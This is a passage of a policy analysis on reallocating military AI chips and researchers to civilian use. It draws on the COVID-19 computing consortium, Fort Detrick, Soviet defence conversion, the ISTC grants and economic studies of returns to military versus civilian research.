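The founders could move so quickly because they required little paperwork. Members accepted a simple statement instead of signing a formal legal agreement. It said they would provide computing and expertise free, at their own risk and without liability to each other. Researchers signed agreements only with the site that hosted their project, which usually took a day or two. An existing system for allocating time on academic supercomputers handled the applications.

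Because the consortium had no contracts, its members limited it to open work that researchers could publish. The founders think this made it less useful to companies developing treatments. The limit also makes it very unlikely that the weapons laboratories offered their classified machines.

Scientists ran more than 115 projects. One, led from the University of Tennessee, identified three approved drugs that stopped the live virus from infecting cells, and two of the compounds it found went into clinical trials. Another modelled how to split a ventilator between patients with different lungs. But the founders call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects close to patient care did worst, partly because those teams had less experience with supercomputers and had trouble getting patient data and working with front-line medical staff. A reallocation aimed at medicine would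 run into the same problems, which more chips would not solve.

It is hard to measure how much the members gave up. The 600 petaflops were capacity that researchers could apply for, and the founders admit they had no common system for recording how much anyone used. No member gave up a machine permanently, and each could go back to its normal work when a project ended.

The founders have since proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve, with agreements negotiated in advance so that members can lend machines quickly in an emergency. They compare it to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the US government call on commercial aircraft. The same kind of agreement could also give armed forces quick access to civilian computers.

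### How fast a converted fleet loses its importance

Computers also lose their importance much faster than most military equipment. Suppose a state's armed forces hold 3 percent of the world's AI compute, transfer all of it to civilian use, and nobody adds to that fleet. The fleet's share then depends on how quickly the rest of the world's compute grows:

share after *t* months = starting share ÷ 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time in months)

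If the world total doubles every ten months, it becomes about 12 times larger in three years, and the fleet's share falls from 3 percent to about 0.25 percent.

Estimates can replace some of these assumptions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Three percent of that is 600,000 H100-equivalents, around the middle of the rough range for what the Pentagon's AI Arsenal could buy. El Capitan, at about 44,000, would be about 0.2 percent of the world total.

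The world's total AI computing power will keep growing while Congress decides whether to fund the AI Arsenal. If that total doubles every ten months, 600,000 H100-equivalents arriving in the middle of 2027 would make up about 0.9 percent of it at first and 0.07 percent three years later.

The doubling time is the weakest number here, because it is still an assumption. Heavier investment could shorten it, and a shortage of money or electricity could lengthen it. The conclusion survives quite a wide range of guesses:

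| World compute doubles every | Growth in three years | A 3 percent share falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64-fold | 0.05 percent |
| 10 months | 12-fold | 0.25 percent |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 0.38 percent |
| 24 months | 2.8-fold | 1.1 percent |

The machines would remain useful even as their share shrank. The fleet would perform as many operations in its third year as in its first, and would serve a cancer institute that needed a fixed amount of computing just as well. But by then the institute could buy the same computing elsewhere for much less, so the gift would be worth less and the military would sacrifice less by giving it. Eventually the owner needs the space and electricity for something better. Livermore's Sierra supercomputer, which was due to arrive in 2018, had been retired by October 2025, according to Gonsiorowski's *LC User Meeting* (2025).

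A military's future computing power depends far more on new purchases than on the machines it already has. A military with 600,000 H100-equivalents that planned to keep pace with the world's computing power, doubling every ten months, would have about 7.3 million after three years. If it gave away half its machines today but still bought everything it had planned, it would have 7 million, or 4 percent fewer. If it kept every machine but halved its purchases, it would have 3.9 million, or 46 percent fewer. Halving purchases would have more than ten times the effect, even though it would not remove any machines on the day the agreement was signed.

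Livermore's own history supports the same point. The laboratory lost all of Sequoia in 2020 but ended up with far more computing power, because it kept its site and its budget for the next machine. It is still buying computers. In June 2026 it began using Lynx, a new cluster of 952 linked computers, to simulate the nuclear stockpile, according to Nextgov's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

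A lasting reallocation would therefore have to cover future purchases, either by capping what the armed forces buy or by reserving a civilian share of each order, as Livermore did with Tuolumne. The Pentagon already describes the chips it wants for the AI Arsenal as an "initial fleet", which suggests it plans to buy more.

An agreement to move military computers to civilian use would have to cover electricity too. A data centre's power connection can outlast several generations of chips, so a military that gave away its chips but kept the connection could refill the building with faster ones. Negotiators could count megawatts as well as chips, and require the military to transfer the site along with the machines.

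Chip supply is the hardest of these to write into an agreement. Factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips a year, and a government with first claim on them could replace the ones it gave away before its own hospitals got any more. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's request would also pay for a new National Security Investment Fund, partly for manufacturing capacity and energy systems. Such spending could add more to a military's future computing power than the chips it owns today, and an inspector who only counted machines would miss it.

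## Whether military research and its staff can be turned to civilian work

Civilian agencies that received military chips would need people to run them, and the armed forces' own researchers are the obvious candidates. No state is known to have redirected its military AI staff on a large scale, so the evidence comes from programs that worked on biological weapons, missiles and nuclear warheads. Governments often found new uses for these programs' buildings but did much worse at keeping their staff.

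A research establishment has buildings, equipment, teams, individual skills and a mission, which is the problem it is funded to work on. People keep their skills when they move, but a team that has learned to work together can fall apart in months, even if all its members find good jobs. A government can convert some of these assets and lose the rest. For example, it can put new staff and a new mission into old laboratories, or close the laboratories and let the scientists take their skills to universities.

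Earle and Komarov, in *Measuring Defense Conversion in Russian Industry*, call a reduction in military output demilitarization, and measure how far an asset has been converted with a ratio:

degree of conversion = what the asset adds in its civilian use ÷ what it added in its military use

Suppose a missile engineer's work was worth 100 units a month to the arms programme, and the engineer now repairs televisions, work worth 20 units a month. The engineer is fully demilitarized, but the degree of conversion is only 0.2. Nobody can observe either value directly, so Earle and Komarov used proxies from a July 1994 survey of Russian manufacturers.

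### Fort Detrick

When President Nixon ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons in November 1969, 1,792 civilians were working on it at Fort Detrick. Many civilian scientists wanted their skills. They had published more than 1,400 papers, helped to develop vaccines, and written the design manual that NASA followed for the laboratory that received its samples from the Moon. Two panels of eminent scientists reportedly urged the government to save Fort Detrick. *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs*, a 1972 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, describes what happened next and compares Fort Detrick with a smaller Army biological complex at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, which lost its mission through the same decision.

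| | Pine Bluff | Fort Detrick |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory space | 41,430 square feet | About 1.8 million square feet |
| Civilian staff in 1969 | About 300 | About 1,800 |
| New civilian user | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asked for the site in January 1971 | National Cancer Institute, which the president named in October 1971 |
| Staff who stayed | All the scientists and technicians and most of the others, under the FDA's plan | 570 by December 1971, mostly support staff |

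Size was part of the difference, but GAO also emphasizes planning. The FDA already wanted a centre for testing the safety of food and drugs, had money for it, and met the Army within two weeks of asking. At Fort Detrick the most likely user was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which was interested but had no detailed plan. In late 1970 Congress considered giving the department $15 million to convert the site, then dropped the idea so that the department could work out what it wanted. Nobody was keen to be the site's landlord either, since that would take about 300 support staff and $6 million. Officials also worried about the association with germ warfare and wanted a new name and a separate access road.

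Most of the staff had gone by the time Nixon announced the cancer centre in October 1971. Only 975 employees were left in April, and the Army released another 347 in August. Of the 570 who remained in December, 147 worked in research, and the Army planned to transfer them to its own Surgeon General. The only group that GAO recorded moving to a civilian agency was 20 people, about 1 percent of the original staff, who went to the Department of Agriculture. Others presumably found civilian jobs themselves, but nobody seems to have tracked them.

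The cancer centre therefore started with almost no staff. A private contractor, Litton Bionetics, opened it in June 1972 with 21 employees, according to DeVine, in *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*. It had 193 after three months, 850 in 1977 and more than 1,400 in 1987. It took about five years to build a staff half the size of the one the Army had dispersed in two years. The laboratory has since done valuable work, and it played a large part in developing a blood test that protected the American blood supply from HIV. It is a good example of converting military buildings to civilian work, but not of converting a workforce.

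Only some of the land and buildings changed hands. Nixon's order covered 68 acres and 67 buildings, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About NCI Frederick*. The whole site had 1,229 acres and 460 structures, so the cancer centre got about 6 percent of the land and one building in seven. The Army kept a communications centre there that still serves the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the U.S. Army history of the site, the military also still needed a defensive biological research programme, and the Army's institute for infectious diseases was due to gain some space from the conversion. A rival state could not have told from the site's new name how much military biological research had ended.

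Timing also decided other cases from those years. In 1969 the Pentagon chose to close a Navy laboratory in San Francisco that studied defence against radiation. The health department expressed interest in June, but gave up because so many staff and so much equipment had gone by August. In Boston, the Department of Transportation was looking for electronics experts just when the space agency NASA no longer needed its laboratory there, and it took over the building and most of the staff in July 1970.

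### The Soviet defence industry

The Soviet Union tried to shift its entire defence industry towards civilian production. At its height, the industry had 2,000 to 4,000 factories and research institutes and between 6.5 and 14 million workers, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* (2013). The American defence industry had 1.4 to 1.9 million workers at the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev's government began the conversion in 1988 and aimed to raise civilian goods from about 40 percent of the defence sector's output to about 60 percent by 1995. By 1990, about 400 defence plants and 100 civilian plants that made military products were converting or planning to convert, according to Soviet statements reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

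The industry's managers had little wish to convert. Command Economies Research's *Conversion of Military Industry to Civilian Production in the USSR* (1992), a study for the Pentagon, describes the programme as a series of defensive responses to political pressure. The managers tried to keep their research institutes, skilled workers, guaranteed supplies and high wages while making more consumer goods. The study concludes that this kind of conversion was economically wasteful and, from a military point of view, easily reversible. Both problems arose because plants kept their weapons engineers and tooling ready for the next order, which let them return to arms production quickly but made their consumer goods expensive.

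Soviet planners also had little idea what things really cost. Officials put military spending at 6 to 8 percent of national output, while critics put it at 20 to 25 percent. About 30 percent of machine-building output was military at Soviet prices, but over 60 percent at something close to world prices. A MiG-23 fighter engine cost 400,000 roubles at home, while foreign buyers offered $2 million for one. With such prices, planners could not tell whether an engine factory would do more good by making washing machines or engines for export.

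Many defence enterprises had made civilian goods for decades, and these goods accounted for 20 to 40 percent of their output. But the enterprises kept civilian and military work almost entirely separate, so the experience did little to prepare the military side for conversion.

Then the economy collapsed, with industrial production falling by 47 percent between 1990 and 1993, according to BICC, a German research institute that specialises in conversion. It argues that civilian factories had many of the same problems as defence plants, so the military nature of the work can't be the only reason conversion failed. Coakley, Graves and Randall (1997) visited Russian defence enterprises expecting managers to be planning for a market economy, but mostly found short-term, opportunistic plans for survival. The government gave managers little guidance. Russia had a law on conversion and a programme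 on paper, but The Moscow Times' *The Conversion Crisis* complained that officials were carrying out neither, and that managers had to guess whether to convert, privatise or shut down.

Much of the workforce moved to civilian work on its own. Tens of thousands of specialists left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen, according to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000). By Earle and Komarov's measure, a physicist who became a market trader would count as almost completely demilitarized but hardly converted. Many who stayed were poorly paid. In a survey for the Carnegie Endowment in eight cities that built nuclear weapons and missiles, 62 percent of workers at these enterprises earned less than $50 a month and more than half of the scientists had taken second jobs, RFE/RL reported.

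One response is that governments shouldn't try to convert particular plants. *Economic Conversion in Perspective* calls the famous conversions after the Second World War largely a myth, and argues that people and capital move to better uses when new industries grow and attract them. That fits the Soviet case fairly well, because people and capital had few growing industries to move to. It also suggests that AI specialists should be much easier to redeploy than Soviet missile designers were, if civilian demand for them holds up.

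### American programmes in the 1990s

After the Cold War, US conversion programmes tried to connect defence firms and laboratories with the country's growing industries. In 1993 the Clinton administration launched the Technology Reinvestment Project with about $470 million. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) ran it with several civilian agencies. Teams of companies, universities and laboratories proposed technologies that both soldiers and civilian customers could use, and had to pay at least half the cost. They submitted nearly 3,000 proposals to the first competition, requesting many times the money available.

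The project was supposed to help defence firms survive budget cuts by finding civilian customers, and to let the Pentagon buy cheaper technology from civilian industry. These aims did not fit together very well, and a contractor could win a grant without moving any engineers out of weapons work. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they attacked the project as an industrial policy that spent defence money on civilian goals. They cut its funds in 1995, and the Pentagon replaced it with smaller dual-use programmes that put military needs first. The project's supporters had defended it as good for the armed forces too, so it was hard for them to object when Congress asked for more military benefit.

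The nuclear weapons laboratories worked with companies through *cooperative research and development agreements*, in which a laboratory contributes staff time and equipment, a company contributes money or its own researchers, and the two divide the rights to the results. A 1989 law allowed laboratories that contractors run for the government, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, to sign these agreements. The Department of Energy's weapons programme spent roughly $200 million a year on them at their peak in the mid-1990s, until Congress cut the funding. By then the laboratories were less worried about their future, because the government had given them the large new job of maintaining ageing warheads without test explosions.

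In 1997 Intel and other chip companies agreed to pay two weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, and the civilian Lawrence Berkeley laboratory $250 million to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print tiny circuits. The companies were willing to pay for the weapons laboratories' unusual expertise in lasers and optics. Chip factories began mass production with the technique about twenty years later and now rely on it to make the most advanced AI chips.

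But Livermore and Sandia kept designing weapons while they did this. The agreement put military skills to civilian use without reducing the military's share, so a rival state would have had no reason to offer a concession in return. An agreement between states would need a matching cut in weapons work, which Congress did not want.

### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

The most direct attempt to move weapons scientists into civilian research was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992 because they feared that impoverished weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to states such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The ISTC began funding research in 1994, and a sister centre in Ukraine followed in 1995.

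According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), scientists applied for the grants in teams by proposing peaceful research, such as work on cancer drugs or reactor safety. Their own government had to approve each proposal and certify which team members were senior weapons scientists. American officials then checked the science, the politics and the risk that the project might help a weapons programme. They usually rejected teams in which fewer than half the members were senior weapons scientists. They also turned down a plan for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same rocket could launch several warheads.

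The centres paid the scientists directly, into their personal bank accounts, so the institutes could not keep the money. The institutes got up to 10 percent of a project's cost for overheads. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. In four and a half months of project work, or roughly 95 working days, a senior scientist would have earned about $2,000, around twice what an average Russian worker earned in a year.

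In 2000 about 6,500 senior weapons scientists, between 9 and 22 percent of the estimated total, worked on American-funded civilian projects. Three-quarters of them did so for four and a half months or less, some for only a few days. The auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did with the rest of their time, so they could not rule out that some were still designing weapons. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal.

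The programme was cheap and popular. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) found that it had reached more than 12,000 scientists and engineers in its first two years and judged it a success, but warned that even one or two determined spies could do serious damage. Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first executive director, counts more than 30,000 former weapons scientists among the eventual participants and puts the cost to donors at over $1 billion. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives larger totals of more than 80,000 scientists and $1.6 billion, but ISTC has since widened its mission beyond the former Soviet weapons complex.

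### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

Ball, a security analyst at Livermore, and Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes across Russia. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that a fifth of the participants would consider working in a "rogue" state. Half of the sample had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and failed, and 38 percent had never applied, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004.

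Among Russian scientists, 12 percent of those with Western grants would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work, compared with 25 percent of those without. According to the conference paper, also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, grants from Russian sources made no such difference. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

The evidence is weaker than that. Scientists chose whether to apply and funders chose whom to accept, so the recipients may already have had better prospects at home and less interest in leaving. Comparing them with unsuccessful applicants would help a little, but the 25 percent figure combines those applicants with people who never applied. With half the sample in each group, the two percentages imply an average of 18 or 19 percent, but Ball's overall figure was 21, perhaps because some people skipped a question. The State Department paid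 for the survey to evaluate its own programme. Russia's atomic ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample left out nuclear weapons designers, who caused the most concern.

Scientists who consider a move also may not make one. Schweitzer wrote in 2000 that few Russian weapon scientists had sold their secrets so far, though some had tried. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, a former director of a Soviet bioweapons institute wrote in a memoir that he was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992.

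The survey is probably more useful on whether scientists can adjust to civilian research. State funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and scientists had to learn to compete for grants. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, based on the same 602 people, finds that most came to view the new system favourably, especially those who benefited from it. In the original survey, 61 percent agreed that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work. Weapons scientists can evidently move to civilian subjects, at least part of the time, when they are paid to do so.

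### Who got the money

The US Department of Energy ran a related programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which aimed to create lasting private jobs for weapons scientists by pairing them with American companies. It used the same kind of cooperative agreement that the laboratories used in the United States. The department reported that the programme had supported over 16,770 people and created 2,790 long-term jobs.

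GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 projects with complete payment records and found that 3,472 of the 6,453 people paid, or 54 percent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to staff. On these projects, 972 people were born in 1970 or later, too late to have done much for the Soviet programmes. The jobs figure was also unreliable. The department credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs, but the institute's officials told the auditors that 160 people had been employed there, mostly part-time.

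The trouble arose partly because the department had no good way to check scientists' backgrounds. Russia would not hand over CVs, and some American laboratory staff said Russian law forbade them to ask. Teams also changed after approval. One project listed 27 people in its proposal and ended up paying 152, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had reviewed the people added.

Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. So a programme meant to draw people away from weapons institutes was helping some of those institutes survive. That could be good for nonproliferation, since a scientist with a job in Russia has less reason to go to Iran. But it would be a serious defect in an agreement between rivals, because the side paying for civilian projects in the other's military laboratories might be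 keeping their staff together for the next arms programme.

Russia eventually decided it did not want the help. By 2006 its officials had begun to lose interest in the Moscow centre. Schweitzer blames the centre's involvement in Russia's security institutions, tight budgets and, probably most of all, the lack of anyone in the government willing to champion it. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the withdrawal in August 2010, and the Moscow office stopped work in July 2015, by which time its secretariat had moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

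### Moving AI specialists

Most of the Soviet scientists' difficulties came from a lack of civilian demand, which AI specialists don't face. American officials worried particularly about bioweapons experts whose skills had no civilian counterpart. By contrast, an engineer who has trained targeting models could train medical ones after learning about the data. The engineer's knowledge of particular sensors, weapons and commanders' habits would no longer be useful, and neither would a security clearance.

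There is no good public count of the people who do this work. At the end of 2023, government auditors found that the Pentagon had not yet defined its own AI workforce or identified who belonged to it. A count of the department's staff would also miss most of the talent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons, and that defence contractors now partner with these companies to use their models.

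Higher pay draws researchers to leading AI companies. Most American civil servants can't earn a salary above about $200,000, although the Pentagon has special schemes for scarce specialists. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million. If salaries are a fair guide to what people produce, a government researcher who moved to one of these companies would have a degree of conversion well above 1. But salaries reflect what a company expects to earn, and the highest offers may be for work on advertising or chatbots. A health ministry would struggle to hire these researchers for the same reason a defence ministry does.

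A government that was serious about it could afford to move military AI specialists into public research. Employing 1,000 of them at $400,000 each would cost $400 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure. Both the headcount and the salary are guesses, but even if they are several times too low, staff would be cheap next to data centres. Giving the recruits useful work would be harder. Fort Detrick's experience suggests that a civilian agency needs a plan and a budget before the military programme closes, not two years afterwards. In AI, any gap would probably have to be much shorter, because good people would have other offers within weeks.

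The same open market makes it easy for staff to return to military work. A researcher could leave a defence ministry for a cloud company and a month later be doing much the same work on a Pentagon contract. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives, from Meta, OpenAI, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab, as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. American officials have also traditionally let people who leave secret work return within about two years without a new background investigation. A state that moved its military AI staff to hospitals could get many of them back faster than it could build a data centre.

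A military AI team might take longer to rebuild than its members' individual skills suggest. They need to know how to connect a model to radar, drones and the officers who use it, and to have worked together long enough to find the faults. Breaking up such a team would probably do more lasting harm to military AI than moving the same number of people who train general models, since companies train such models anyway. It would also be harder to agree on, because these teams are the last thing a government would want to give up.

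An agreement that listed names or head counts would run into the problems that GAO found in Russia, and people would change jobs far more often. Limiting the money for military AI projects and contracts seems more promising because it would restrict the military work itself, whoever did it. A determined government could still hide such projects in other budgets.

Governments could also free civilian researchers from military restrictions, which would not require anyone to change jobs. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that the small gap between civilian and military AI gives governments a reason to limit what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they work with. They also describe civilian scientists being drawn into defence programmes, often without clear disclosure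 or a way to opt out. They cite American proposals to put military AI centres in universities and China's policy of military–civil fusion. Much of this is a forecast, as their table of risks lists scenarios and the restrictions they identify as already in place are mainly export controls on hardware. They expect similar rules for software and algorithms.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that universities and companies declare their own boundaries. An institution would disclose its military funding, keep civilian and military staff, models and money apart, and protect students from being drawn into classified work they did not choose. They observe that such declarations used to be common and that many institutions have quietly dropped them. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February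 2025. A university could adopt these boundaries without waiting for a treaty, but they would be of limited value to a rival state because the university could later drop them.

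## What a country gains by moving research from military to civilian aims

A state that ended a military AI programme would lose some security, even if every transfer of chips and scientists went smoothly. Supporters of reallocation argue that it would gain more than it lost. Economists call the expected economic gain a *peace dividend* but measure it in different ways. *Military Spending, the Peace Dividend, and Fiscal Adjustment* (Davoodi, Clements and colleagues, 2001) lists studies that looked for it in faster growth, higher saving, more social spending, or lower deficits and taxes.

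The argument for moving research from military to civilian aims is that military projects use scarce scientists, equipment and money, that civilian research does more for the public, and that people and machines move to civilian research when military projects end. There is good evidence that civilian research brings high returns. It is much less clear that military research holds it back, and governments have a poor record of passing the savings from ended military projects on to scientists.

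### Does military research hold back civilian research?

If engineers are scarce, a bigger missile budget leaves fewer of them to work on medical scanners, which economists call *crowding out*. But a defence contract can also increase private research, or *crowd it in*, by paying for a laboratory that a company then uses for its own products.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, found that when government research funding rose by 10 percent, companies raised their own research spending by about 5 percent, an effect called crowding in. Productivity rose as well. The data cover industries in OECD countries, most of which are rich, and individual French companies. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which would make their funding look more effective than it is. To get round this, the economists predicted each industry's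 funding from changes in defence research, which depend more on wars and politics than on how promising an industry is.

A cut in defence research would probably shrink private research in the same industry. The country as a whole might still gain, because the study mainly covers the industries that get the money and could miss losses in others. If an aerospace company hires engineers away from a medical-device company, the loss falls on a different industry and may even make the gain in aerospace look larger.

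In *Crowding-out Innovation*, Atanassov and Nanda (2026) tracked how 20,245 publicly traded companies responded between 1950 and 2014 to events that suddenly raised expected American defence spending, such as the start of the Korean War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Three years after a typical increase (one standard deviation), companies had 3.9 percent fewer patents, and their patents attracted 2.3 percent fewer citations, but companies in military-related industries innovated more. Atanassov and Nanda think the government's extra borrowing made it harder for other companies to raise money, and companies with weak finances did suffer most. They are cautious about cause and effect, since wars change many things besides borrowing.

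If they are right about borrowing, their result supports spending less overall but does little to support reallocation. A treasury that borrows a billion dollars to buy chips competes for loans just as much whether the chips go to hospitals or to the army.

AI chips are scarce in the short run, but the armed forces own such a small share that giving it up would do little to ease the shortage.

### What civilian research returns

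The most useful figures come from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which examined the research money Congress had given five major agencies since the Second World War. It picked out the large funding changes that did not simply reflect the state of the economy, then tracked American productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital, for 15 years after each change.

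For civilian research, they looked at funding increases large enough to raise the government's stock of research by 1 percent. Productivity barely moved for several years, then rose by about 0.2 percent. Part of that gain came from new schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built in the same period. After removing that part, the two economists estimate that 1 percent more civilian research capital raises output by up to 0.06 percent. The return on an extra dollar is then:

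annual return = 0.06 × (output ÷ civilian research capital)

Civilian research capital has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP since the war, so an extra dollar of it adds roughly $1.50 a year to output (0.06 ÷ 0.039). Fieldhouse and Mertens's own calculations give $1.40 to $2.10, far more than they find for public infrastructure.

The estimate depends heavily on the space race. Leaving out either NASA's money or the late 1950s and early 1960s barely changes the estimate but makes it much less certain. A government that suddenly doubled its research budget would probably earn a lower return than the historical average, because the best projects tend to get money first.

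The results for defence research were unclear. Productivity seemed to rise between two and eight years after a funding increase and then fall back, and estimates of the lasting effect range from negative to positive. Secrecy may explain some of the difference from civilian research, since companies can't build on results they never see. Another likely cause is that up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, whereas civilian increases put much more into basic research. Defence research might also take more than 15 years to pay off. Its long-run return is therefore unknown, not zero, so nobody can subtract it from the civilian return to calculate the gain from moving a dollar.

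Even on generous assumptions, the gain would be small relative to the national economy. If Congress moved all of the $2.2 billion the Pentagon requested for AI research to civilian agencies, annual output would eventually be $3 billion to $5 billion higher until that research became outdated. This assumes that each dollar moved adds $1.40 to $2.10 a year and that the defence research would have returned nothing. The gain would be an excellent return on $2.2 billion, but only about a hundredth of one percent of American output. It seems unlikely to persuade a president who thinks the money buys an advantage over China.

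The estimates don't show what a data centre is worth to civilians either. They largely leave out purchases of large research facilities and their equipment, which American statisticians mostly count separately from research.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | What it asks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | Do companies do more research when their industry gets more government research money? | Yes |
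| Atanassov and Nanda | Do American companies innovate more after a sudden military build-up? | No, except in military-related industries |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Is the whole American economy more productive 15 years after a rise in research funding? | Yes for civilian research, unclear for defence |

All three results can be true at once. A defence contract can help an aerospace company while the borrowing that pays for it hurts a software company and secrecy keeps the research from everyone else. Moretti and colleagues also compare more government research with less. Reallocation would keep the total the same but change its purpose, so a country could gain from it even if defence research were clearly better than none.

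Studies of growth cover military spending as a whole, including soldiers' pay and ships as well as science. Dunne and Tian (2013), in *Military expenditure and economic growth*, surveyed nearly 170 works and found increasingly strong evidence that military spending lowers growth, especially in studies with data from after the Cold War. Spending fell in many countries in that period, which gave economists more variation to study.

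The economic effects of the military cuts of the 1990s are hard to isolate. Davoodi and colleagues studied 100 countries between 1972 and 1994, leaving out the former communist economies because their data were poor. Military spending averaged 4.1 percent of GDP up to 1989 and 3.6 percent afterwards. They attribute 66 percent of the decline to easing international tension, which they measured using the number of nuclear tests and the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. They attribute another 26 percent to easing regional tension. Peace also helps trade and investment directly, so faster growth after 1990 wasn't necessarily a result of smaller armies. An agreement on AI that left the United States and China as suspicious of each other as before might bring much less economic benefit.

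Forecasts from the time were optimistic about the long run. Knight, Villanueva and Loayza (1995), in *The Peace Dividend*, simulated military cuts in a growth model and found a substantial gain, because military spending had held back investment. The book chapter *Military Spending Cuts and the Global Economy* put the eventual gain from moderate cuts at about 0.4 percent of world output a year. In that model, the countries that cut most lose while others gain, which is an argument for sharing the costs internationally. Rising defence spending could lift activity at first, but it could also push up prices and crowd out social spending, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

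### Where the savings go

Governments can spend military savings on purposes other than those an agreement intends. In 1992, when the United States was spending $295 billion on defence, the Los Angeles Times' *Let's Use the 'Peace Dividend' to Rejuvenate U.S. Science and Technology* argued for putting the savings into research. But according to Foreign Policy In Focus, which favoured conversion to civilian work, 80 percent of the $81 billion in defence savings under President Bill Clinton went to reducing the federal deficit. That may have been good policy, but it did little to employ scientists.

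Other countries did a little better. Davoodi and colleagues found that when tensions eased, the non-military share of government budgets rose. But that share includes everything from hospitals to interest on debt, so its growth is only weak evidence of more spending on science.

The closest test of how such a shift affects researchers comes from American universities. The Pentagon was one of their largest funders between 1945 and 1970, and the most important in the physical sciences and engineering. Under political pressure, it had cut this funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that after the cuts, universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists with Pentagon money were more likely than their peers to leave, and many went into industry. Some became more likely to patent,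 but science-based innovation in the affected fields seems to have declined overall. Military technology also suffered in the long run, because fewer PhDs joined defence companies.

So the freed scientists did not simply continue the same work with civilian funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens's data are consistent with this. Increases in American defence research have tended to come before increases in civilian government research, so a cut in defence research might well lead to a cut in civilian research.

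Chips are easier to hand over than a budget, but they too can replace purchases that civilian agencies had already planned. For example, a health agency that planned to buy 5,000 chips might cancel its order after receiving 10,000 from the army. Civilians would then gain only 5,000 chips, and the treasury could spend the savings on anything, including new chips for the army. American grant programmes often address this with *maintenance-of-effort* rules, which require the recipient to keep up its own spending. An agreement could include similar rules, although a rival would struggle to prove what the health agency would have bought anyway.

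### What defence demand has built

Military money has also paid for some of the most useful civilian technology of the last century. The Pentagon's research agency funded ARPANET, which grew into the internet, and the US military built the GPS satellites that drivers now use to navigate. Military buyers can support a new technology before there is civilian demand for it. *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022) reports that they made up 63 percent of the laser market in 1969, and finds that companies invest in science partly to win government contracts.

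Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020) describes research by Gross and Sampat on the American research office of the Second World War, which signed more than 2,200 contracts worth $7.4 billion in today's money. By 1970, relative to pre-war levels, American patenting was more than 50 percent higher than British or French patenting. But the office paid for medicine as well as weapons, and Crooked Timber's *War and technological progress* (2015) argues that wartime governments mostly developed ideas from earlier basic research, as when they mass-produced penicillin by taking scientists away from the kind of work that had discovered it.

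The political version of this argument seems stronger to me than the historical one.

 

*Guns and butter* (2014), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation policy, argues that American innovation lost its sense of purpose and much of its funding when the Cold War ended. If legislators will pay for research only when it promises security, cutting military research reduces research of every kind. The university cuts of the 1970s are consistent with this argument.

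Military demand, though, matters much less for AI than it did for lasers. Companies already buy chips and train models on a larger scale than any defence ministry, so the market doesn't need military demand to get started. Military demand still matters for products with few other early buyers, such as software that lets a drone fly without a radio link.

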